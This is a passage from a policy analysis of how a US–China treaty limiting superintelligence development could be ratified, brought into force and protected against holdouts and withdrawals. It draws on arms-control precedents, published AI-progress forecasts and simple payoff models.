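For AI, this route has a practical advantage besides its lower threshold, because the same bill can approve the agreement and require American companies to obey it. When Congress handles these steps separately, the law binding companies can come late. It passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, eighteen months after the convention had taken effect.

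**A sole executive agreement** needs only the president, so it could be ready in days. It can bind the United States internationally, but the president can carry it out only with existing powers. Those probably cover chip exports and the government's own AI programmes, but probably not an order to private companies to stop training models. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because no law authorised it. The 1961 act is another obstacle, at least for a halt that covers military AI.

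China might also doubt that an agreement resting on one president's word would last. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal did not need Senate approval because it was a political agreement instead of a treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. President Trump later withdrew from it. The entry-into-force clause should count "ratification, acceptance or approval", so that any lawful US method of joining satisfies it. China can then decide before signing whether to insist on a vote in Congress.

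### China can move quickly once its leaders decide

Under a 1990 Chinese law on treaty procedure, the foreign ministry, usually with the other ministries concerned, sends a signed treaty to the State Council, China's cabinet. The State Council reviews it and passes it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions. If a majority of the committee approves, China's president ratifies the treaty and the foreign ministry deposits the ratification document. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval unless they conflict with Chinese law, in which case they must go to the Standing Committee.

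The committee normally meets every two months and almost never rejects what the State Council sends it. The formal steps could therefore take a few weeks. In practice, the wait depends on how long the leadership takes to decide:

- **Paris Agreement:** China signed on 22 April 2016. The Standing Committee approved it on 3 September and China deposited its ratification the same day, 134 days after signature.
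- **Chemical Weapons Convention:** China signed in January 1993, and the Standing Committee approved the convention in December 1996. China then held on to its ratification until 25 April 1997, the day the United States deposited its own.
- **Nuclear test ban:** the government sent the treaty to the legislature by 2000, and the Standing Committee has still not approved it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute Chinese delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies, all of which would have a stake in a treaty on superintelligence. The first two cases also suggest that China prefers to act at the same time as the United States. If so, a US delay would be the most likely cause of a Chinese one.

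### How long arms control treaties have taken

The table counts days from signature, or from the day the treaty opened for signature, to entry into force.

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Three named states | 66 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | United States and Soviet Union | 130 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | United States and Soviet Union | 176 |
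| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Five states, including three named | 256 |
| New START (2010) | United States and Russia | 303 |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Any 50 states, then 90 days | 569 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three named states and 40 others | 612 |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | All signatories, then 10 days | 721 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 22 states, including three named | 1,080 |
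| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Any 50 states, then 90 days | 1,220 |
| START I (1991) | United States and Soviet Union, later five states | 1,223 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any 65 states, then 180 days, and at least two years after opening | 1,567 |
| Open Skies (1992) | 20 states, including those due to receive the most flights, then 60 days | 3,570 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | United States and Soviet Union | 6,005 |
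| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | 44 named states, then 180 days | Over 11,000, still not in force |

Treaties that needed only two or three named states had both the shortest and the longest waits in the table. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took two months, while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground tests, took more than sixteen years. The three treaties that any states could bring into force took between a year and a half and a little over four years. Those figures don't measure how long the most important states took to join. The 2017 treaty outlaws nuclear weapons, but Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* reports that none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

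The closest parallel to a US–China condition is the treaties between Washington and Moscow. Between 1972 and 2010 the two signed nine treaties limiting nuclear weapons or nuclear explosions, not counting protocols, and both had to ratify each one. Four took effect within about a year. START I took more than three years, because the Soviet Union broke up and Russia would not complete the exchange until Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two 1970s treaties on nuclear explosions did not take effect until 1990, largely because American administrations wanted better verification first.

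The other two never took effect. President Carter asked the Senate to put off SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both legislatures approved START II, but the Russian parliament attached conditions that the US Senate never met. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if the Senate or the Standing Committee attached demands on the other side to its approval.

Only four of the nine treaties were in force two years after signature, and the median wait was about three years and four months. All nine were with the same rival, so they are weak evidence of how long ratification would take with a different one, and the United States and China have never concluded a bilateral arms control treaty. Two years is still a reasonable figure for testing the clause, and may even be optimistic.

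### What the Uppsala study can say about design

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a question related to whether better drafting could shorten the wait. At a two-day research sprint run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in April 2026, they used the centre's database of 128 arms control agreements to study the ratification gap, meaning the states that have signed an agreement but not ratified it. They tested whether the gap was related to how many verification mechanisms an agreement had, whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether it was bilateral or multilateral.

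None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, which is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty that would need intrusive inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably matters most, but they base this on earlier research and individual cases, not on the 128 agreements. They also warn that some of their counts are out of date. For example, their database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while UN records list 25.

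The study did not measure time or test entry-into-force conditions, so it cannot settle whether those conditions matter. The size of the gap can be a poor guide to whether a treaty works. The nuclear test ban has a gap of under 5 per cent but isn't in force, while the Outer Space Treaty has a gap of 27 per cent and took effect in less than nine months.

### What AI developers could do in the meantime

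METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how fast the leading developers are progressing. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI's help with the research.

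At twice the old pace, a two-year wait for ratification would allow as much progress as four years used to. At 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the same wait would allow as much as 2.6 to 6 years did. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

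The pace may not stay at double. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress also comes from more computing power, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms, in turn, depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work, so Cotra's simple model squares the figure, which gives a four- to ninefold speed-up in the work itself. An allowance for ideas getting harder to find brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff report. If better AI keeps increasing the speed-up, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

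Forecasters disagree about how far this will go:

- **AI Futures Project:** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.
- **Paul Christiano:** the head of the Alignment Research Center sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*.
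- **Dwarkesh Patel:** the podcaster expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).
- **Ege Erdil:** the Google DeepMind researcher gives about a 20 per cent chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and has a median date of 2040 for full automation, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

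All of these except Erdil's and Patel's are explicitly forecasts for a world without a deliberate slowdown, which is also the situation a treaty faces while it waits. To compare them, suppose that the chance of reaching each forecaster's milestone is the same every day. The table gives the chance that developers reach it while the treaty is pending, for a treaty signed now. (Patel gives no probability. On a 2030 date, a two-year wait would use up most of the remaining time.)

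| Forecast | 66 days (Limited Test Ban Treaty) | 180 days (test ban's built-in delay) | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 7–15% | 17–36% | 53–84% |
| Christiano | 7% | 18% | 56% |
| Erdil | 2% | 5% | 19% |

These are chances of building very capable AI, not of catastrophe, and the milestones differ somewhat. Assuming a constant daily chance is also crude. If progress keeps accelerating, the true figures would be lower for short waits and higher for long ones. Nobody has negotiated the treaty yet, so the real wait would start later, when less time may be left.

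On the AI Futures Project's numbers, a treaty that waits two years will more likely than not take effect too late. On Erdil's, it would probably still take effect in time, but a one-in-five chance of missing the deadline is a large risk to accept because a legislature is slow. Erdil's forecast leaves time to seek a full treaty with Senate consent. The shorter forecasts are a reason to use whichever American route is fastest, even if the result is easier to reverse.

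These dates are too uncertain for a drafter to rely on heavily. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model put the chance of the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's findings below 4 per cent. Forecasts could change this much several times during a two-year wait, in either direction.

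### Cut the built-in delay

Some of the wait comes from the treaty text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the nuclear test ban treaty, sets a 180-day delay after the last ratification it needs. It received that ratification, its 65th, on 31 October 1996 and took effect on 29 April 1997.

An AI treaty between two required states could do without such a delay. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, the 1987 missile treaty and New START all took effect on the day the last required states handed over their ratifications. New START then gave the two sides 45 days to exchange data and let inspections begin after 60. A superintelligence treaty could likewise apply its training limit from the first day and phase in its other requirements. The drafts discussed earlier give states 120 days after entry into force to declare their chips, so delaying entry into force by 180 days would move that deadline to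 300 days after the last ratification.

The delay would also give companies a known deadline. A developer could use the 180 days to finish a large model, which the drafts would then allow it to keep.

The best argument for keeping some delay is that a government may be unable to enforce the limit on the first day. This happened with chemical weapons, where the American law came late despite a fixed wait. It would be better to have each required state confirm, when it deposits its ratification, that the necessary laws are in force. That could postpone the deposit, but only for as long as the lawmaking takes, and the two countries can pass their laws at the same time. Inspectors can train before entry into force, as the test ban's Preparatory Commission has shown.

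Even the 30-day wait in the sample clause that names the United States and China would carry a 3 to 7 per cent chance of the treaty taking effect too late on the AI Futures Project's figures, and about a 1 per cent chance on Erdil's. If the two countries deposit their ratifications together, they gain little from the wait, and the treaty can take effect the same day.

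## Stop one holdout from blocking the treaty

A treaty that requires both the United States and China to ratify might never enter into force if one of them signed it and then left it with the legislature. Drafters can limit this risk by letting states waive the condition for themselves, allowing the condition to be lowered after a deadline or by a vote, starting some duties early, or replacing a stalled treaty with a second one. The objection to all of these is that they weaken the assurance that made the condition attractive, because a state could end up bound while its rival stays free. How much this matters depends on the duty, since the objection is decisive for some duties in an AI treaty and hardly relevant to others.

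### Let each state waive the condition for itself

The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, combined a very strict condition with a way around it. Its Article 28, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, had four requirements:

- Every eligible state in the region had to ratify the treaty.
- Outside states with territory in the zone had to ratify a protocol applying the ban there.
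- All nuclear powers had to ratify a second protocol, promising to respect the zone.
- Members had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA.

Any signatory could waive some or all of these requirements for itself, when it ratified or later. If it waived them all, the treaty took effect for it at once. Koplow notes that the clause was a compromise between Mexico and Brazil over how strict the condition should be.

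The treaty first took effect on 22 April 1968. By 25 April 1969, eleven states had ratified it and waived the entry-into-force requirements, according to FAS's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*. Under Article 28, the treaty's agency would be set up only once eleven states had done this, so the first few members did not have to run it alone. Supporters urged every eligible state to waive the requirements, and within eight years of signature the treaty was in force for about three-quarters of them. *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty*, a short history, puts the number at 23 states by January 1989.

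But Argentina and Brazil, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, were not among them. The dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, except Cuba's, which comes from NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

| State | Ratified | In force for that state |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | January 1968 | May 1994 |
| Chile | October 1974 | January 1994 |
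| Argentina | January 1994 | January 1994 |
| Cuba | October 2002 | October 2002 |

Brazil ratified the treaty early but declined to waive its entry-into-force conditions, so the treaty did not bind it for another 26 years. The waiver clause probably did little to bring Brazil or Argentina in. The treaty took effect for them after civilian governments had replaced military ones and the two countries had agreed, in 1991, to inspect each other's nuclear sites. But the clause gave the willing states a working treaty in the meantime. If states had ratified on the same dates without it, the treaty would have bound nobody until Cuba became the 33rd party in 2002.

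Copying Article 28 word for word into an AI treaty would allow one state to be bound while another that has ratified is not. The article's first requirement is that other states ratify, and a state can ratify without being bound, as Brazil did. Suppose the treaty names five states, and the United States waives every requirement except China's ratification. If China then ratifies but waives nothing, the United States must halt, while China can carry on until the other three ratify. The clause should therefore let a state insist that the treaty be in force for China, and should bring it into force for both at the same moment.

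With that correction, partial waivers work well if negotiators insist on a long list. In this example South Korea is the holdout.

| Required state | Ratified? | Whom it still insists on | Treaty in force for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | China | Yes |
| China | Yes | United States | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | United States and China | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | All four others | No |
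| South Korea | No | – | No |

The United States and China are still assured that neither will be bound without the other, and South Korea can no longer block the treaty. South Korea also faces more pressure to join, because the drafts' restrictions on selling chips and equipment to non-parties now apply to it.

If the list names only the United States and China, a waiver lets other countries start registers and inspections among themselves. It would also let the United States halt before China ratified, which could be worth doing for a few months while it has a lead. Tlatelolco has a suitable safeguard. A state that believes its supreme interests are at stake can withdraw its waiver on the day it gives notice, whereas leaving the treaty takes three months. An AI treaty could make the waiver expire automatically after, say, six months, which is shorter than the newer estimates of how long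 China would need to catch up.

### Let a deadline or a vote lower the condition

A treaty can also lower its entry-into-force condition automatically after a set time, as the Trans-Pacific Partnership did after two years. Alternatively, it can let the states that have ratified by then hold a conference with the power to bring the treaty into force for those that agree. Koplow describes this second design but gives no example of a treaty that used it for entry into force. The closest parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the decision on how long it would last to a conference held after 25 years. That conference extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

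The nuclear test ban treaty's conferences look similar but have no such power. Article XIV lets them decide only on measures "to accelerate the ratification process" (printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The declaration for the September 2025 conference lists fifteen measures, including regional seminars, legal assistance and a contact list of countries willing to help with outreach.

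The conferences also decide by consensus, so giving them the power to relax the condition might not have helped. Britain and Russia had insisted on the strict list, and both had ratified by 2000, so either could have blocked a change.

For an AI treaty with five required states, an automatic deadline could read, "If this treaty has not entered into force 90 days after it opens for signature, ratification by the People's Republic of China and the United States of America shall be sufficient." This would sharply reduce the other three states' leverage. In the earlier bargaining example, four states had ratified and each stood to gain 2, so the fifth could demand up to 8. Suppose those gains build up evenly over ten years, and the four would gain just as much without the fifth. If the fifth state can only delay the treaty by 90 days, the most it can demand falls to about 0.2.

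A state that would rather join late may let the deadline pass. The treaty can discourage this by reserving the first elected seats on its council for states that ratify in time.

No deadline should automatically remove the United States or China from the list of required ratifiers, because the treaty's main duty makes little sense without both. If one of them stalls, a conference could still decide what to do, but its decision should bind only the states that vote for it. Otherwise, countries with no advanced AI industry could form a majority and bind the United States to a halt that China had not joined.

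Whatever the mechanism, the waiting period must be short. The test ban's ratifiers had to wait three years for their first conference, which would be far too long at the current pace of AI research.

### Apply part of the treaty from signature

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states may agree to apply a treaty, or part of one, provisionally before it enters into force. They can do this in the treaty itself or in some other way, such as a separate treaty or a conference resolution. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the UN's International Law Commission, explains that the duties a state takes on this way are legally binding unless the states agree otherwise. A state that breaks them is responsible for the breach, just as it would be if the treaty were in force.

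But provisional application is much easier to end. Unless the states agree otherwise, each can stop by announcing that it does not intend to join the treaty, and no general notice period applies. An AI treaty should set one, because a government would have no time to respond if its rival resumed training without warning.

States use provisional application mostly in bilateral treaties. Germany has agreed to it in some 51 bilateral treaties since 1949 but only 19 multilateral ones, according to German Practice in International Law's *Germany’s position and practice on provisional application of treaties* (2021). Among multilateral arms control treaties, the Arms Trade Treaty lets a state declare, when it signs, that it will apply the core rules on weapons exports at once. In 2013, Syria announced that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, although the convention has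 no clause allowing this. No party objected, and inspectors were in Damascus about two weeks before the convention formally bound Syria. A Security Council resolution had also ordered Syria to admit them.

Three parts of an AI treaty are obvious candidates:

- **A technical secretariat** could recruit inspectors, write manuals and test equipment, as the test ban's Preparatory Commission does.
- **Chip declarations** could begin at signature, so that states would have finished much of the work of finding and registering their chip clusters by entry into force.
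- **A temporary training limit** could stop developers from racing to finish large models while legislatures deliberate.

#### What domestic law allows

The International Law Commission warns that provisional application is not a way of bypassing domestic procedures. A US president can agree to it without the Senate, but only for duties that existing powers cover. Congress would have to appropriate money for a secretariat. Existing powers may cover declarations, because President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and a new one would depend on Congress keeping the act's powers in force. A limit on private training runs would probably need a new law, for the same reasons that a sole executive agreement could not impose such a limit.

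China's government has more direct control over its companies and already requires developers to register public chatbots. A limit that conflicted with existing Chinese law would presumably still have to go to the Standing Committee.

A government that promises more than its own law allows cannot later use that law as an excuse. If a president agreed to a training limit without the power to enforce it, the United States could be in breach as soon as a company ignored the limit. States can prevent this by writing an exception for domestic law into the agreement. Some European free trade agreements, for example, let a state apply them provisionally, before they enter into force, only if its "constitutional requirements permit".

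A vague exception can also cause disputes. The Energy Charter Treaty excused signatories from provisional duties that were inconsistent with their laws. Russia signed that treaty but never ratified it, and in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Dutch courts then spent years on the case, partly over what the exception covered. An AI treaty should instead list the duties that start at signature, and each government should confirm before signing that it has the power to carry them out.

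#### Why it can weaken the pressure to ratify

If provisional application works well, governments may see little reason to bring the treaty into force. The provisional tariff rules of 1947 lasted almost half a century. The International Law Commission also mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force but that governments kept applying provisionally past their planned expiry dates. Koplow reports that some experts opposed provisional application of the test ban for this reason, fearing it would give states outside the treaty "a screen" to hide behind.

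In the two-state example, each state gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race, and the political trouble of ratifying lowers a government's payoff by 0.5. If a provisional limit has no end date, a government gets 3 without ratifying and 2.5 if it ratifies, so it will not ratify. If the limit ends after six months, refusing to ratify leads back to the race and a payoff of 1, so ratifying is better, provided that the other government ratifies too.

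An end date helps only if governments expect it to hold, and they will be tempted to extend it when the alternative is to restart a dangerous race. The treaty could limit them to one extension of fixed length. It could also withhold some benefits from states until they ratify, such as a vote on the Executive Council and access to the other side's inspection reports. The prospect of going without similar benefits helped win US Senate consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

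The United States applied the 1994 seabed mining agreement provisionally for four years while the treaty waited for the Senate's consent. The Senate never gave it, and US provisional participation ended in 1998.

### Repair a treaty that is already stuck

If the text contains none of these devices, states cannot simply amend it. The test ban's amendment article applies only "after the entry into force", which holdouts are blocking. Even then, a single negative vote would defeat an amendment.

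Koplow proposes a second treaty instead, called an implementing agreement. It would copy the whole test ban by reference and add a waiver modelled on Tlatelolco's. Each state would make two choices:

1. **How to join the agreement:** by signature alone, by a signature that takes effect after a year, or by signature and ratification.
2. **When the test ban should bind it:** at once, after a year, or only when all 44 required states have ratified.

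The test ban's terms would take effect a year after twenty states accepted them. A state could also change its mind, for example by first waiting for a rival and later going ahead without it. Members would also have to ratify the original treaty, so any required state that joined would bring that treaty closer to entry into force.

One objection is that states ratified on the understanding that the treaty would bind nobody until all 44 had joined. Koplow replies that a state that wants that condition can keep it for itself but has no right to stop others from making their own agreement. The result would be two groups of members with different duties and a complicated division of costs.

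A more practical problem is that twenty states could not order an inspection, which takes 30 votes in the Executive Council. The treaty would be in force without the inspections that were the main reason for reviving it. The agreement would need a higher threshold for entry into force or a smaller council.

#### The 1994 precedent

Koplow's model is the 1994 seabed mining agreement described earlier. The Law of the Sea Convention received its 60th ratification in November 1993 and was due to take effect a year later with its original mining rules. Governments could not amend it before then, and afterward they would have had to wait ten years to amend most of its provisions. They finished the new agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the Convention took effect.

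Its drafters made joining easy. They avoided the word "amendment", which could have forced governments to take the entire convention back to their legislatures. A state that had already ratified the convention could sign the new agreement and become bound after a year without ratifying again, and sixteen states did so. The UN General Assembly also endorsed the agreement with no votes against, which made it hard for anyone to insist on the old rules. As of September 2016, eighteen states had accepted only the original convention, but none had insisted on the original mining system.

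This shows that states can lawfully rewrite a treaty before it enters into force. It is weaker evidence that they can overcome a holdout, because the convention already had all the ratifications it needed. States changed the convention's content to attract more members, whereas the test ban's problem is its entry condition. Gabriella Venturini, a legal scholar whom Koplow cites, thinks the circumstances of 1994 were unique and considers it "highly unlikely" that test ban states would attempt something so complex.

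An amendment meant to rescue a stalled treaty can also fail, because it may need approval from the same legislatures. In 1997 the United States and Russia signed a protocol to START II because delay in the Russian parliament had made the treaty's deadlines for destroying weapons unrealistic. The protocol moved some of those deadlines to the end of 2004 or 2007. But both legislatures had to approve the package again, and they never both did, so neither the treaty nor the protocol took effect.

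For an AI treaty, a repair of this kind would probably come too late. The talks that led to the 1994 agreement began four years earlier, in 1990. It would be safer to put the power to change the entry condition in the entry-into-force article, because that article applies as soon as states adopt the text. The article could let the United States and China remove any other state from the list of required ratifiers by a joint notice to the depositary.

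If China never ratified, a second treaty among the remaining states should not copy all of the first. A full copy would bind the United States to an open-ended halt while China continued, which the original condition was meant to prevent. The remaining states could keep the chip controls, declarations and inspections, and tie any training limit to what China does.

### Decide which duties can start early

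The lost assurance matters only if a state would suffer by acting before its rival. That depends on how much the rival could gain in the meantime and whether the state could reverse what it had done, so the answer varies by duty.

| Duty | Earliest safe start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a secretariat and train inspectors | At signature, by any willing state | It costs money but gives a rival no lead |
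| Restrict chip exports to states outside the treaty | At signature, by the main suppliers together | A supplier acting alone would lose sales to the others |
| Give notice of large training runs | At signature, by the United States and China together | Either can stop if the other does |
| Declare chips and data centres | At signature, with sensitive details sealed | A government cannot take back what it has revealed |
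| Limit training | At signature only if both powers agree, and for a fixed period | A state that stops alone can be overtaken |
| Open military sites to inspectors | After the treaty binds both | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Destroy chips or close factories, if the treaty requires it | After the treaty binds both and inspections work | It would take years to reverse |

Declaring data centres is difficult because spies and saboteurs could use the list to choose targets. At signature, each government could encrypt its full declaration, deposit it with the UN Secretary-General, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. When the treaty entered into force, the governments would exchange keys, and inspectors could check the lists against what they found. The sites would stay secret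 until then, and no government could change its declaration undetected after seeing how negotiations went. A government could still lie in the original file, but it would have to choose the lie before it knew which sites inspectors would visit.

The training limit is the most valuable duty to start early and also the most dangerous. If both powers accept it for six months and China secretly breaks it, the United States would probably still be ahead, because China would need more than six months to catch up, according to the newer estimates. China has less protection because it starts behind, and secret American work would widen the gap. It might reasonably ask for access to some American data centres before agreeing to the limit. If the two governments can't settle that, the training limit should wait for entry into force, and the duties above it in the table can still start early.

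Drafters can also reduce the danger of waiting without binding anyone early. The existing drafts let developers keep the large models that exist when the treaty enters into force. A treaty could instead let them keep only those that exist at signature. Once it took effect, developers would have to shut down any model trained above the limit after signature. If a required state never ratified, nobody would have given anything up. But a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on a training run would have to consider that it might soon lose the model.

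## Provide for a required state that later leaves

States have to meet an entry-into-force condition only once. If China ratified a superintelligence treaty and left two years later, the treaty would stay in force, and the United States would still have to observe the training limit. The named-state condition would have protected the United States from being bound without China only until the treaty took effect.

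### Why the treaty survives a departure

The rule comes from Article 55 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A multilateral treaty does not end merely because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The article mentions only the number of parties, but its reasoning should cover named states too. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which the convention is based, explains that an entry condition concerns only the start of a treaty. Negotiators who want the condition to keep applying after that can easily write this into the treaty.

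A few treaties end if too few parties remain. A convention on women's political rights ends if it has fewer than six parties, a customs convention on commercial vehicles if it has fewer than five, and a convention on measuring inland vessels if it has fewer than three. A superintelligence treaty would instead need protection against losing one particular member.

If the United States and China were the only parties, the treaty would end if either left. Withdrawal becomes a problem once a third state joins. If the Netherlands had joined before China left, the United States would still be obligated to the Netherlands to maintain its halt.

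General treaty law offers the United States little help:

- **Breach:** Article 60 lets a party suspend its own duties when another's serious breach radically changes every party's position. But a withdrawal that follows the treaty's rules is not a breach.
- **Changed circumstances:** Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and a treaty with an exit clause plainly foresees exits. The International Law Commission expected this ground to matter "seldom or never" for treaties that a party can end by notice.
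- **Its own withdrawal:** the United States could leave too, but only after the notice period.

If the treaty required 12 months' notice and the United States gave notice on the day it received China's, the treaty would stop binding both on the same day. If the United States waited until China had left, it would stay bound for another year. In Gan's example, a follower that resumes work after a two-year pause catches up in 5.7 months, so China could catch up during that year and then pull ahead for about six months.

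### The treaty that one notice could end

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, by contrast, allowed any required state to end the treaty for all of them. It limited the battleships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, and all five had to ratify it before it took effect, which took about eighteen months. Under Article XXIII, a state that wanted to end the treaty had to give two years' notice, and the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. All five states then had to meet in conference within a year of the notice (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

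Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest possible date. It objected to the fixed ratios, which allowed it 315,000 tons of battleships against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito added that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly but none had agreed. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied that the limits would still apply for two years, which left time to negotiate.

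The negotiations failed to keep Japan in the Washington treaty. According to the U.S. Department of State's *London Naval Conference, 1935*, the conference opened on 9 December 1935, just inside the one-year limit. Japan walked out on 15 January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

The United States, Britain and France kept part of it in their *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed in London in March 1936, which limited the size of individual ships but no longer capped whole fleets. If a country outside the treaty built ships above the limits, each party could exceed them too, but only as far as it thought its security required, and only after three months' notice and consultation. The parties used this clause in 1938 to raise their battleship limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000, after Japan would not say whether it was building larger ones. Japan had begun building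 the Yamato, of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

The Washington rule ensured that Japan could not build freely while its rivals remained bound. It is hard to tell whether it also discouraged Japan from leaving, because Japan left on the first date the treaty allowed. One clear drawback was that the rule also ended the limits between the United States and Britain, although neither had asked for that.

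### MIRI's exit clause

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. Article XV lets a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months it must:

- help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves; and
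- remove all its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or disable them permanently.

A state that leaves can still face the draft's Protective Actions, which range from sabotage to military strikes. The If Anyone Builds It draft has the same terms, except that its proposed agency supervises the removal.

Scher and colleagues want a high barrier to leaving because one departure could set off others. They acknowledge that the duty to give up chips goes beyond anything they readily found in past treaties. They also note that penalties can fail, as they did with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

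The clause works least well against the United States and China, the two states that matter most. The Executive Council must approve where a departing state's chips go, so a departing China could veto every proposed destination, though it would still have to disable the chips. Once China had left, the United States would be alone on the council and could rewrite the agreement for every remaining party. If both states gave notice, both would have to remove their chips, but no comparable power would be left to check that they had.

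A departing power might also keep its chips. It would be in breach, but Article 70 of the Vienna Convention would release it from any further duties, including inspections, on the day its withdrawal took effect. The other parties would then have to rely on sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues cite strikes on Iraq and Iran as military precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be far less believable.

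### Would a major power ratify on those terms?

The United States probably wouldn't accept the clause as it stands. By the figures given earlier, it has about 14 million H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $450 billion at the 2025 price of an H100. American governments are also used to leaving treaties easily. The ABM Treaty and the 1987 missile treaty each required six months' notice, and the United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2019 without surrendering anything.

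The clause is also hardest on a government that leaves because its rival has broken out of the treaty. In the two-state example, a working treaty is worth 3, an open race 1 and stopping alone 0, and ratifying subtracts 0.5. With these payoffs, a government that would be left disarmed by a breakout should ratify only if it puts the chance of one below 50 per cent. If it could instead resume the race on equal terms, it could accept a chance of up to 75 per cent.

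Some governments might still want the clause. If two rival governments both believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, neither would expect to need its chips for a race, and each would welcome the destruction of the other's. But the clause would also bind their successors, who might not share that belief, and an American president would have to persuade current senators who might not share it.

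An exception for breach would make the clause easier to accept. A state should be able to keep its chips if it leaves after inspectors confirm that another required state broke the training limit. The accused state must not be able to block that finding, as it could in a council that works by consensus.

Scher and colleagues also list tougher measures that they left out of their draft. Each power could fit its chip clusters with switches that let the other shut them down permanently, but a government would hesitate to give a rival a way to damage its economy. The powers could move key data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. New chips could require regular approval from several parties to keep working. This last measure seems the easiest to accept because withholding approval would disable chips gradually, but it would not cover existing chips,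 and the approval mechanism would have to resist tampering.

### Three rules for the states that remain

The treaty must also specify what happens to the remaining parties. The table uses the same payoffs. It assumes that the departing state keeps its chips and that the other required state races once it is free to.

| Rule | Departing state | Other required state | Chip controls against the departing state |
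|---|---|---|---|
| The others stay bound | 2 or 4 | 0, until its own notice runs out | Continue |
| The treaty lapses for everyone | 1 | 1 | End |
| The training limit is suspended and a conference meets | 1, or 3 if it returns | 1, or 3 if the other returns | Continue |

**If the others stay bound**, a government that values racing alone at 4 and staying at 3 gains by leaving. The other required state can protect itself by giving notice as soon as its rival does. So one notice would tend to lead to a second, and the treaty could lose both powers even though only one wanted to leave.

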